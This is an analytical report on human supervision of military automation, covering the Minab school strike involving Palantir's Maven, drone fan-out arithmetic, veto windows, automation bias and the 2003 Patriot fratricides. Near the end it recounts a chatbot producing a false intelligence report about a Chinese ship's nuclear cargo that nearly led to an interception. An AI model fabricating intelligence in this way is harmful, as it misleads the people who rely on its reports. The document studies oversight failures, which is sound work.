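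An accurate no-strike list might have caught the mistake. But Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

### A thousand targets in a few days

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, summarising Bloomberg's findings, says staff had days to do work that would previously have taken weeks or months, and had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. The New Indian Express attributes the rush to the collapse of diplomatic talks shortly before the war.

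In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking how they fitted an operation's aims. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. But preparing the list faster did not update its entries, and the Minab site, entered under its old classification, was among the targets the software recommended for the first day.

Senior officers were apparently warned before the attack. Common Dreams relays a CNN report in which three sources said military officials received messages about out-of-date intelligence behind the target list and went ahead. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on the same report, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the attack began. A general warning about such a long list is less useful than a warning about one building, but it would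 still have been a reason to check the oldest entries near homes and schools first, or to postpone strikes on them.

The site still went through the usual human review, which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, image specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If five reviewers work independently and each misses one error in five, only about one error in 3,000 will get past them all. But if all five rely on the same old entry, they will tend to miss the same error, and five reviews may be little better than one.

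American doctrine has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Nobody outside the inquiry seems to know whether Central Command, the headquarters in charge, used it to recheck the Minab target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command that failed to verify its intelligence had no excuse. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

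Staff cuts removed another chance to catch the error. In a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), senators say Hegseth cut civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands by more than 90% and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of these posts for the Iran campaign. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, which officials attributed both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

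Bloomberg's sources could not say whether this review would have saved the school. It would probably have had a better chance than the others, because it includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. Whoever did the mapping would have had a reason to look at a new satellite image, which would have shown the football pitch.

### What Central Command expected of Maven

Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the inquiry. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often develop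 expectations that differ from the contract.

Palantir may be right about the contract and still have sold a system that encouraged the misunderstanding. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, so an officer could reasonably assume that it compares them. The result resembles automation bias, except that people were relying on the software for a check it did not perform. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

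People have disputed since the first weeks whether AI was to blame at all. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the people who built the target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare old and new satellite pictures, and even an internet search would have turned up the school. Human reviewers usually check targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer comparison of images for any that look odd, but a reviewer who had only the old picture would have had little reason to request one.

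Bloomberg's later account lists over-reliance on AI as one cause. Both explanations can be true, because people left the entry uncorrected for years, software then carried it into a strike plan in minutes, and some staff who might have checked it thought the software already had. Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes such models as scanning and summarising documents. Neither says software decided to attack the school.

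People approved the Minab strike, as Pentagon policy requires, so by the usual definition they were in the loop. The strike was a failure of stored knowledge and of review, not a case of a weapon choosing a target by itself. It is still a warning for on-the-loop control, because a supervisor with the power to stop the missiles would have needed a reason to do so, and there was none in the database. If an autonomous drone had relied on the same entry, even fewer people could have checked it.

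### Counting the dead

The best-supported count is at least 157 dead, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. Airwars identified all 157 by name from many sources. At least 95 other people were injured.

Other figures differ mostly because they come from different dates or ways of counting. In March, a representative of Iran's teachers' unions gave TIME (2026) a total of about 175, at least 108 of them children. Iranian state media settled on 168, a number that Iran's footballers later wore on their jackets at the World Cup. In April, the prosecutor in Minab revised it to 156 after DNA tests on unrecognisable remains. That total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that the investigative outlet Drop Site News also counted at least 156 dead,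 with 120 children and 26 teachers.

Airwars keeps 168 as its upper estimate because it cannot rule out further deaths. Its page also still shows an older minimum of 152, from before it had matched more of the names. Bloomberg reported in June that nearly 200 people had died, a figure that none of the later counts supports. By September, Bloomberg was reporting more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

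### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April, and officials later described the report as nearly complete. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

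In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released before the elections. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also sought its release. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site summarising an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike.

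Most of what is known about the American side therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation. Several news organisations and satellite pictures support the main points. The details about Maven depend much more on Bloomberg's sources, because the September articles in other outlets mostly repeat its reporting.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, though the mission's report is not binding. President Trump had said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon's report could at least settle whether anyone vetted the target,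 who received the warnings about old data, and why people at Central Command believed that Maven was checking it.

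## How many machines one person can supervise

On-the-loop control is supposed to let one commander direct more force. For drones, that means fewer pilots per aircraft. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the US Air Force's work on drone capabilities, said that the service could not keep having people fly each Predator and Reaper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wanted to put the pilot "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small drones that largely flew themselves, while people still decided on airstrikes. The size of that fleet depends on how often each drone needs help and how long the help takes.

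### Time alone and time needed

Researchers call the number of robots one person can run effectively "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. The estimate is:

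number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

A hypothetical patrol drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. One person can supervise 90 ÷ 10 + 1 = 10 of these drones, because while the first flies alone, the supervisor has time to attend to nine others before the first needs attention again.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot's neglect time shortens when there are more obstacles and lengthens when the robot slows down, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a better ratio of drones to operators by selling a slower drone. Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then calculated the effort from those figures. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in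 *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out how a robot's autonomy and the design of its controls affect the time a person has for other robots.

Supervisors who don't trust a robot also return to it sooner than they need to, as the soldiers in the SESU simulations did. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. They found that the two most common models overestimate how many robots people can handle. If a supervisor trusts the drone for only 40 of the 90 seconds it can manage alone, the standard formula gives 5 drones instead of 10.

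### Machines that wait their turn

With ten drones, the supervisor in the example is busy for all of a 100-second cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor can handle at most seven drones.

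Nor do drones politely take turns. If two need help at the same moment, one has to wait, and it may fly into danger in the meantime. A drone also waits when the supervisor hasn't noticed that it has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

number of machines = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds, the limit falls from 10 to 90 ÷ 30 + 1, or 4. This correction is rough because the wait depends on the number of drones. With only four drones, each would wait less than 20 seconds, so the true limit would lie between 4 and 10. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as a cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

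In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences on a timetable. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or officer cadets, but none had flown drones operationally. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that upset the plan and one with 13. The software had four versions, with three people using each. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is a form of on-the-loop control.

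In the busier session, waiting cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Even the version with the veto lost 36%, which would reduce a capacity of ten drones to about six. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users focused so much on perfecting the timetable that they lost track of the drones. When operators turned to a drone in trouble, they took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with it. The simulation ran several times faster than real time and each group had only three people, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that automatic firing did not remove the waiting.

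*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports more encouraging results. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, the largest team one person could manage was always at least as big as the standard estimate. The robots also covered ground much faster when the person helped them in a well-chosen order instead of first come, first served. These results may not carry over to combat, where the work is less steady than in a survey.

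### When many machines need help at once

Contact with the enemy changes both times in the formula. Suppose new threats cut the time each drone can fly alone to 20 seconds, and harder decisions raise the attention it needs to 20 seconds. Even with no waiting, one person can then supervise only 20 ÷ 20 + 1, or 2, drones. A supervisor who set out with ten would need to give them 200 seconds of attention in every 40.

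Drones also tend to need attention at the same time, because a convoy or an ambush affects every drone nearby. On a quiet patrol, problems such as a low battery or a faulty camera arise independently. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) warn in *Humans and Autonomy*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that neglect and interaction times are useful only if supervisors can predict when each machine will need them. They consider such prediction impractical in many combat situations.

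The six drones over the valley road are set to give a 40-second warning before attacking. If a convoy arrives and all six flag targets at once, a supervisor who needs 20 seconds per truck can check two, and the other four attacks go ahead unchecked. With a person in the loop, the drones would wait for approval, and the supervisor would finish checking the sixth truck after two minutes, by which time it might have reached the village or escaped. That delay would be noticeable. With a person on the loop, the attacks aren't delayed, so the patrol seems to be going well even though four of them were never checked.

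A commander can reduce this danger by setting the drones to announce no more than two attacks at a time. This gives up some of the speed that made on-the-loop control attractive, but only when the supervisor is overloaded.

The number of drones a person supervises can also change suddenly, for instance when they take over a colleague's. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight reduced it. The viewers didn't control anything, so the experiment tested only how well they kept track of the drones. The result is still a reason to hand over drones a few at a time when possible.

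### Commanding a swarm as one unit

Supervisors can escape some of these limits by commanding groups of machines. A person who can manage four groups of 25 drones, for example, supervises 100 drones. DARPA's OFFSET programme tried this with real vehicles. In its last trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two teams sent flying and ground robots into a mock town.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two commanders who usually took turns running one team's swarm through a virtual-reality headset, without driving each vehicle. On the main days the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commanders to quarterbacks, who choose a play and make small adjustments.

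Software estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. About 3% of the estimates showed overload. On the morning when distinguished visitors came to watch, the figure was 16% for the first 35 minutes. Vehicles had blocked one another at take-off. The commander would normally have let them clear the blockage themselves, but stepped in early to get the swarm moving. The longest overload, 3 minutes 35 seconds, came later that morning while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

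These are impressive results for a swarm of this size, but they probably make the system look better than it is. Both commanders had helped to build it and used it every week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model, which is a serious gap because so much of the job is visual. A few minutes of overload did no harm in an exercise, but in the valley, 3 minutes 35 seconds would cover five 40-second veto windows in a row.

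The other team, from Northrop Grumman, had one operator run 174 vehicles at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) presents this as proof that one person can control more than 150 drones. The operator could start a mission with only nine commands, but a separate commander decided what the swarm should do next. The team also had an engineer watching the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff and a network engineer. That made 13 or 14 people in all, or about 13 vehicles per person. The swarm mostly scanned the town, because navigation errors kept the ground robots from entering buildings.

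The "targets" in the town were printed markers that showed the robots what each object was supposed to be. In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected 600 markers in about 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. Some only labeled buildings. But if each had been a real object that took a person 20 seconds to identify, checking all 600 would have taken ten people the whole 20 minutes.

A ratio such as one person to 174 machines is a poor measure of control over attacks. Ordering a swarm to search a town takes about the same effort for 20 drones as for 200. But every target adds to the work of checking, and a larger swarm usually finds more targets. One person may therefore be able to command a swarm but not to supervise its attacks.

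### Drone teams in Ukraine

Most of the groups Ukraine has fielded are much smaller, and people still choose their targets. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a group from the company Swarmer in which one operator controls a scout and two bombers. The group reportedly had its first success in September 2025. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. Starting with three aircraft is sensible because the operator has only one target to check. Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25.

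Another system, Pasika, sends small attack drones to an area, where they circle until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. A soldier in Ukraine's National Guard said it had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown individually. If he is right, the number of drones one person can supervise need not collapse in heavy fighting. The drones are already there when the assault comes, so the operator can spend the critical minutes on targets. A drone that has to wait can keep circling, though its battery soon runs down.

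Mukhina reported in *One pilot, five bombers* (August 2026) that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, had put one operator in charge of a five-bomber raid to save manpower.

The clearest published benefit is in carrying supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly by themselves until the last few minutes, when the operator takes over each in turn. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system. This before-and-after figure comes from one unit, and other changes could explain part of the increase.

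The formula works well for cargo flights. If a drone flies autonomously for 27 minutes and needs 3 minutes of manual control, one operator can handle 27 ÷ 3 + 1, or 10, drones, as long as they are launched one after another so that they arrive three minutes apart. An attack on several targets is harder to stagger this way because the targets may all drive away.

Larger swarms are still mostly a plan. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (May 2026), a deputy commander of Ukraine's armed forces called the current projects "not yet large-scale" but thought mass use was possible in the coming years. Swarmer's chief executive said the technology was not ready to decide which targets mattered. The head of The Fourth Law, a company that makes drones more autonomous, called swarms "completely overrated".

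### The people behind each drone

Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a preprogrammed route, according to The Straits Times. Large drones need far more people. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* quotes the retired general David Petraeus and the scholar Isaac Flanagan, who wrote that each continuous Predator patrol required nearly 150 people. They argue that as demand grew, the armed forces ran short of trained staff and the organisation to support them before running short of aircraft.

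Reducing the number of pilots would change that total less than Baker hopes. Suppose 20 of the 150 are pilots, working in shifts, and new software lets each pilot handle four patrols. Each patrol then needs the equivalent of 5 pilots instead of 20, which reduces the total by 15 people, or 10%. The mechanics still have to service the aircraft, and the analysts have just as much video to watch. If the Air Force uses the spare pilots to fly more patrols, it will need more mechanics and analysts, unless software takes over some of their work too.

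Automation can also reduce the ground crew. At Fort Campbell, people walked among the drones swapping batteries, but Northrop Grumman's team also tried a trailer that stored, charged and launched drones automatically. The trailer had two landing pads, so it suited a steady flow of drones better than a mass launch.

The Pentagon is planning for far more autonomous systems. Its 2027 spending proposal would raise the budget of its lead office for drone warfare, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, about 240-fold, from $226 million to $54 billion. Petraeus and Flanagan warn that much of this money will be wasted unless the armed forces first work out how to buy, use and maintain the weapons and train people on them. Two DARPA projects are meant to help a few operators direct many more robots. One would let machines form teams among themselves, and the other would let them do more of their own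 reasoning without a link to a data centre. Both could reduce the time operators spend on each machine, but neither would handle repairs.

### A thousand targets in a day

The same arithmetic applies to people who review targets at a headquarters. Rickli gives a figure of up to 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. At that rate, ten teams working in parallel without breaks would have about 14 minutes for each target.

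Fourteen minutes is enough to compare a recent satellite picture with a database entry, but leaves little time to investigate if the two don't match. The headquarters would need about 42 teams working at all times to spend an hour on every target, and at least twice as many in total if each team worked a 12-hour shift.

Ten teams could give each target at most 14 minutes on average during that day, but staff do much of their review before a campaign begins. That earlier work can make a short check reasonable if it is still up to date, but for the school in Minab it was not.

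The time available for each target can also differ widely from the average. If 900 of the thousand had already been through a full review and needed only a five-minute check, ten teams would have about 99 minutes for each of the other 100. But if 500 of the thousand came up for review in the first four hours, the same teams would have less than five minutes for each of those.

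## Whether a supervisor can notice an error and stop it in time

Staff who review targets at a headquarters may have minutes for each one, but the supervisor of a machine that has already begun to act often has only seconds. In that time the supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene, and get an order to the machine. All of this must happen within the veto window, the time in which someone can still stop the action.

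### Fourteen seconds of work in an eight-second window

Suppose a drone signals that it will attack a van and releases its weapon 8 seconds later. The supervisor is watching another drone and takes 3 seconds to notice the signal. The supervisor then needs 6 seconds to work out that the van is probably an ambulance and 4 more to decide to stop the attack, and the order takes 1 second to reach the drone. The drone releases its weapon while the supervisor is still identifying the van, and the order arrives 6 seconds too late, 14 seconds after the signal.

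A faster radio would save a second at most, because nearly all the time goes on noticing and thinking. Better design can shorten those steps, as these invented figures show:

| Design | Notice | Understand | Decide | Send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 14 s |
| With an alarm for each new target | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 12 s |
| With the alarm and a rule to stop if in doubt | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 9 s |
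| With the alarm, the rule and a close-up picture | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 s |

Only the last design gives the supervisor enough time to stop the attack, with one second left over. The improvements also have drawbacks. People start to ignore an alarm that sounds for every target, and a rule to stop if in doubt will halt some attacks that should have gone ahead. If the van is parked, it would be simpler to have the drone circle for another ten seconds.

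Supervisors' speed varies, so it is more useful to ask how often they stop a wrong attack in time. Suppose they notice 80% of wrong attacks, correctly judge 70% of those they notice, and get the order to stop through in time in 50% of the cases they judge correctly. They would then stop 28% of wrong attacks (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28). The other 72% would go ahead, although none of the three rates looks terrible by itself.

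Multiplying them assumes that the three are independent, for example that supervisors are no better at judging the errors they notice than the ones they miss. This is often untrue. Fog makes an error harder to notice and harder to judge, so successes tend to occur together and the real figure may be above 28%. But people who take care to judge correctly may also take longer, which would lower the figure. With these three figures, the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Testers can avoid the assumption by measuring the share of errors noticed, then the share of those judged correctly, then the share of those stopped in time.

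The calculation also helps in deciding what to improve. Raising the chance of noticing an error from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the overall chance of stopping it only to about 32%, whereas a longer window that raised the chance of intervening in time from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to 50%.

### Why watching is harder than doing

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and respond when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

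Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A supervisor may therefore miss a larger share of a machine's errors as the machine becomes more reliable.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the general in charge of the US Army's air defence centre wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

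A supervisor who is awake and looking at the screen may still have lost track of the situation. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with software that either advised them or decided for them, and then made the software fail. After the failure, people who had let the software decide took longer to make decisions themselves. They could still report what was on the display, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from working on the problem to watching the software solve it. In the van example, this would lengthen the understanding step, which at 6 seconds was already the longest.

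Supervisors also lose skills they don't use. Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts that are too hard to automate, so an operator has to take over in unusual situations with less practice than before. Patriot, the Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, is a partial example. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that the officers controlling it had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". The briefing attributed this to the choice of training, so automation was not the only cause.

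Automation bias can also keep a supervisor from noticing an error. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. All those who responded to it shut the engine down, though the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

Two studies published in 2024 tested decisions closer to military ones. Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people in a simulated drone operation to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task set in a national-security scenario. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined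 to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short introductory course could therefore leave a supervisor more trusting than no course. Both studies tested civilians, so trained officers might do better or worse.

### Stopping the machine when it is right

Supervisors can also trust a system too little, as the soldiers in the SESU simulations may have done when they kept interrupting their swarms. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it, even when it was more accurate than they were.

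Suppose a swarm makes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. A supervisor who stops 28% of the wrong ones prevents five or six. If the same supervisor also stops 5% of the 980 correct attacks, 49 are lost, or nearly nine for each wrong one prevented. That could be a very good trade-off on a road used by civilians, where a missed truck may come back tomorrow, but it would be a poor one for a ship defending itself against missiles.

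Vaccaro and colleagues' review of human-AI combinations suggests that this problem will grow. Wilson and colleagues point out that the combinations lost performance where the AI was better than people alone, but gained where it wasn't. As machines improve, a supervisor's interventions may therefore do more harm on average unless the supervisor has information the machine lacks.

Sometimes people do have such information. Military Times describes how Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A supervisor watching from a distance would have seen the machine gun but not the panic on the man's face.

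### A Tornado on the radar as a missile

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are among the best-documented failures of this kind of supervision. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it, and an operator can also abort a missile in flight. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, describing its automation as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", though the usual military term for automatic mode would be "on the loop".

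Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and targets are much harder to identify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for a person to manage each step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, the Army became complacent after the war and relied too much on automatic mode.

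In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence task but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

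A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the object an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The object was an aircraft, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen aboard, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names as Kevin Main and David Williams.

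If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them about general threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

Much had gone wrong before their minute began:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The board thought the description should have matched the known Iraqi threat.
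- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery could send the encrypted IFF challenge but had not loaded the codes for the simpler one that all coalition aircraft also used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they didn't have the wider picture of who was flying where.

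The board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route. McCarthy, who analysed the accident in an MIT thesis, notes that the board found no fault with the crew. They had noticed the alert and acted in time, but they did not understand it, because the screen showed them a conclusion and they had very little to check it against.

According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, which would put them in the loop. Hawley links both of that year's shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Whether the crew was in the loop or on it, having a minute to decide did not help, because they had been trained not to use that time.

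### An order that fired by itself

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby. This was meant to force a pause, since nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, interference from radars made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. Hawley recounts that the tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it could. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

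The safeguard had turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought there was enough evidence after launch for the director to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director could abort the missile, but first had to realise that it had been launched by mistake, with less time to do so than before the launch.

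The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down amount to one error in about 20,000 flights, but they were also two of the 11 targets it engaged, or 18%. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know the second figure, while training that told them to trust the system fit the first better. Some American pilots also had reason to distrust Patriot. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot unit that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy one.

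Investigators disagree about the underlying cause. Hawley blames naive trust and poor crew preparation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly uses Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as a case study of how an organisation's policies affect automation bias. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues instead that contractors developed the software without enough contact with the soldiers who would use it, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented the malfunction. The evidence from the Tornado case supports both explanations. The software's description of a missile was already too broad, and the crew's training made them less likely to question it.

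### What changed after 2003

The British recommended testing every aircraft's IFF with a ground authority after take-off and changing the Tornado so that its cockpit would warn of any IFF failure. By May 2004 they were making these changes. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air-defence systems, and new software, displays and training that would give operators more control. It was also puzzled that encrypted IFF had failed in many exercises and nobody had found the money and determination to fix it. The American armed forces have since replaced that version of encrypted IFF with a newer one.

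The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study what had gone wrong, and he led its efforts to improve the crews' vigilance. Yet he wrote in 2017 that the Army still did not fully understand how much Patriot's environment differed from Safeguard's. He had grown less optimistic about automation over the years and had come to think the technology might be the easiest part to fix.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

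An error that people caught in 2026 had much more time to spread. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme.

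Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarizes CNN's account in detail. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, and the officials who received it treated it like any other.

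Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the mistake about the cargo. The military then called off the operation.

People caught the error, but CNN's sources did not name them, and Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that how they found it is also unknown. If a routine check caught it, that would be reassuring, because the next false report would probably undergo the same check. But if it was caught only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next one might get through.

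CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. In Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), a Pentagon official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to rigorous verification. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

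If CNN's account is right, people were in the loop at every stage. They had far longer than a Patriot crew, because a boarding party and aircraft take time to get into position, but they still did not stop the error before aircraft were in flight. The second use of AI may have made the error harder to catch, since people are more likely to question an odd answer in a chat window than the same answer in the usual format, which looks like the work of a professional who has checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI made it much easier to be confident without knowing.

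Time pressure may also have contributed. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some intelligence officials told CNN AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. One source said similar AI fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, which have no single set of rules for using AI.

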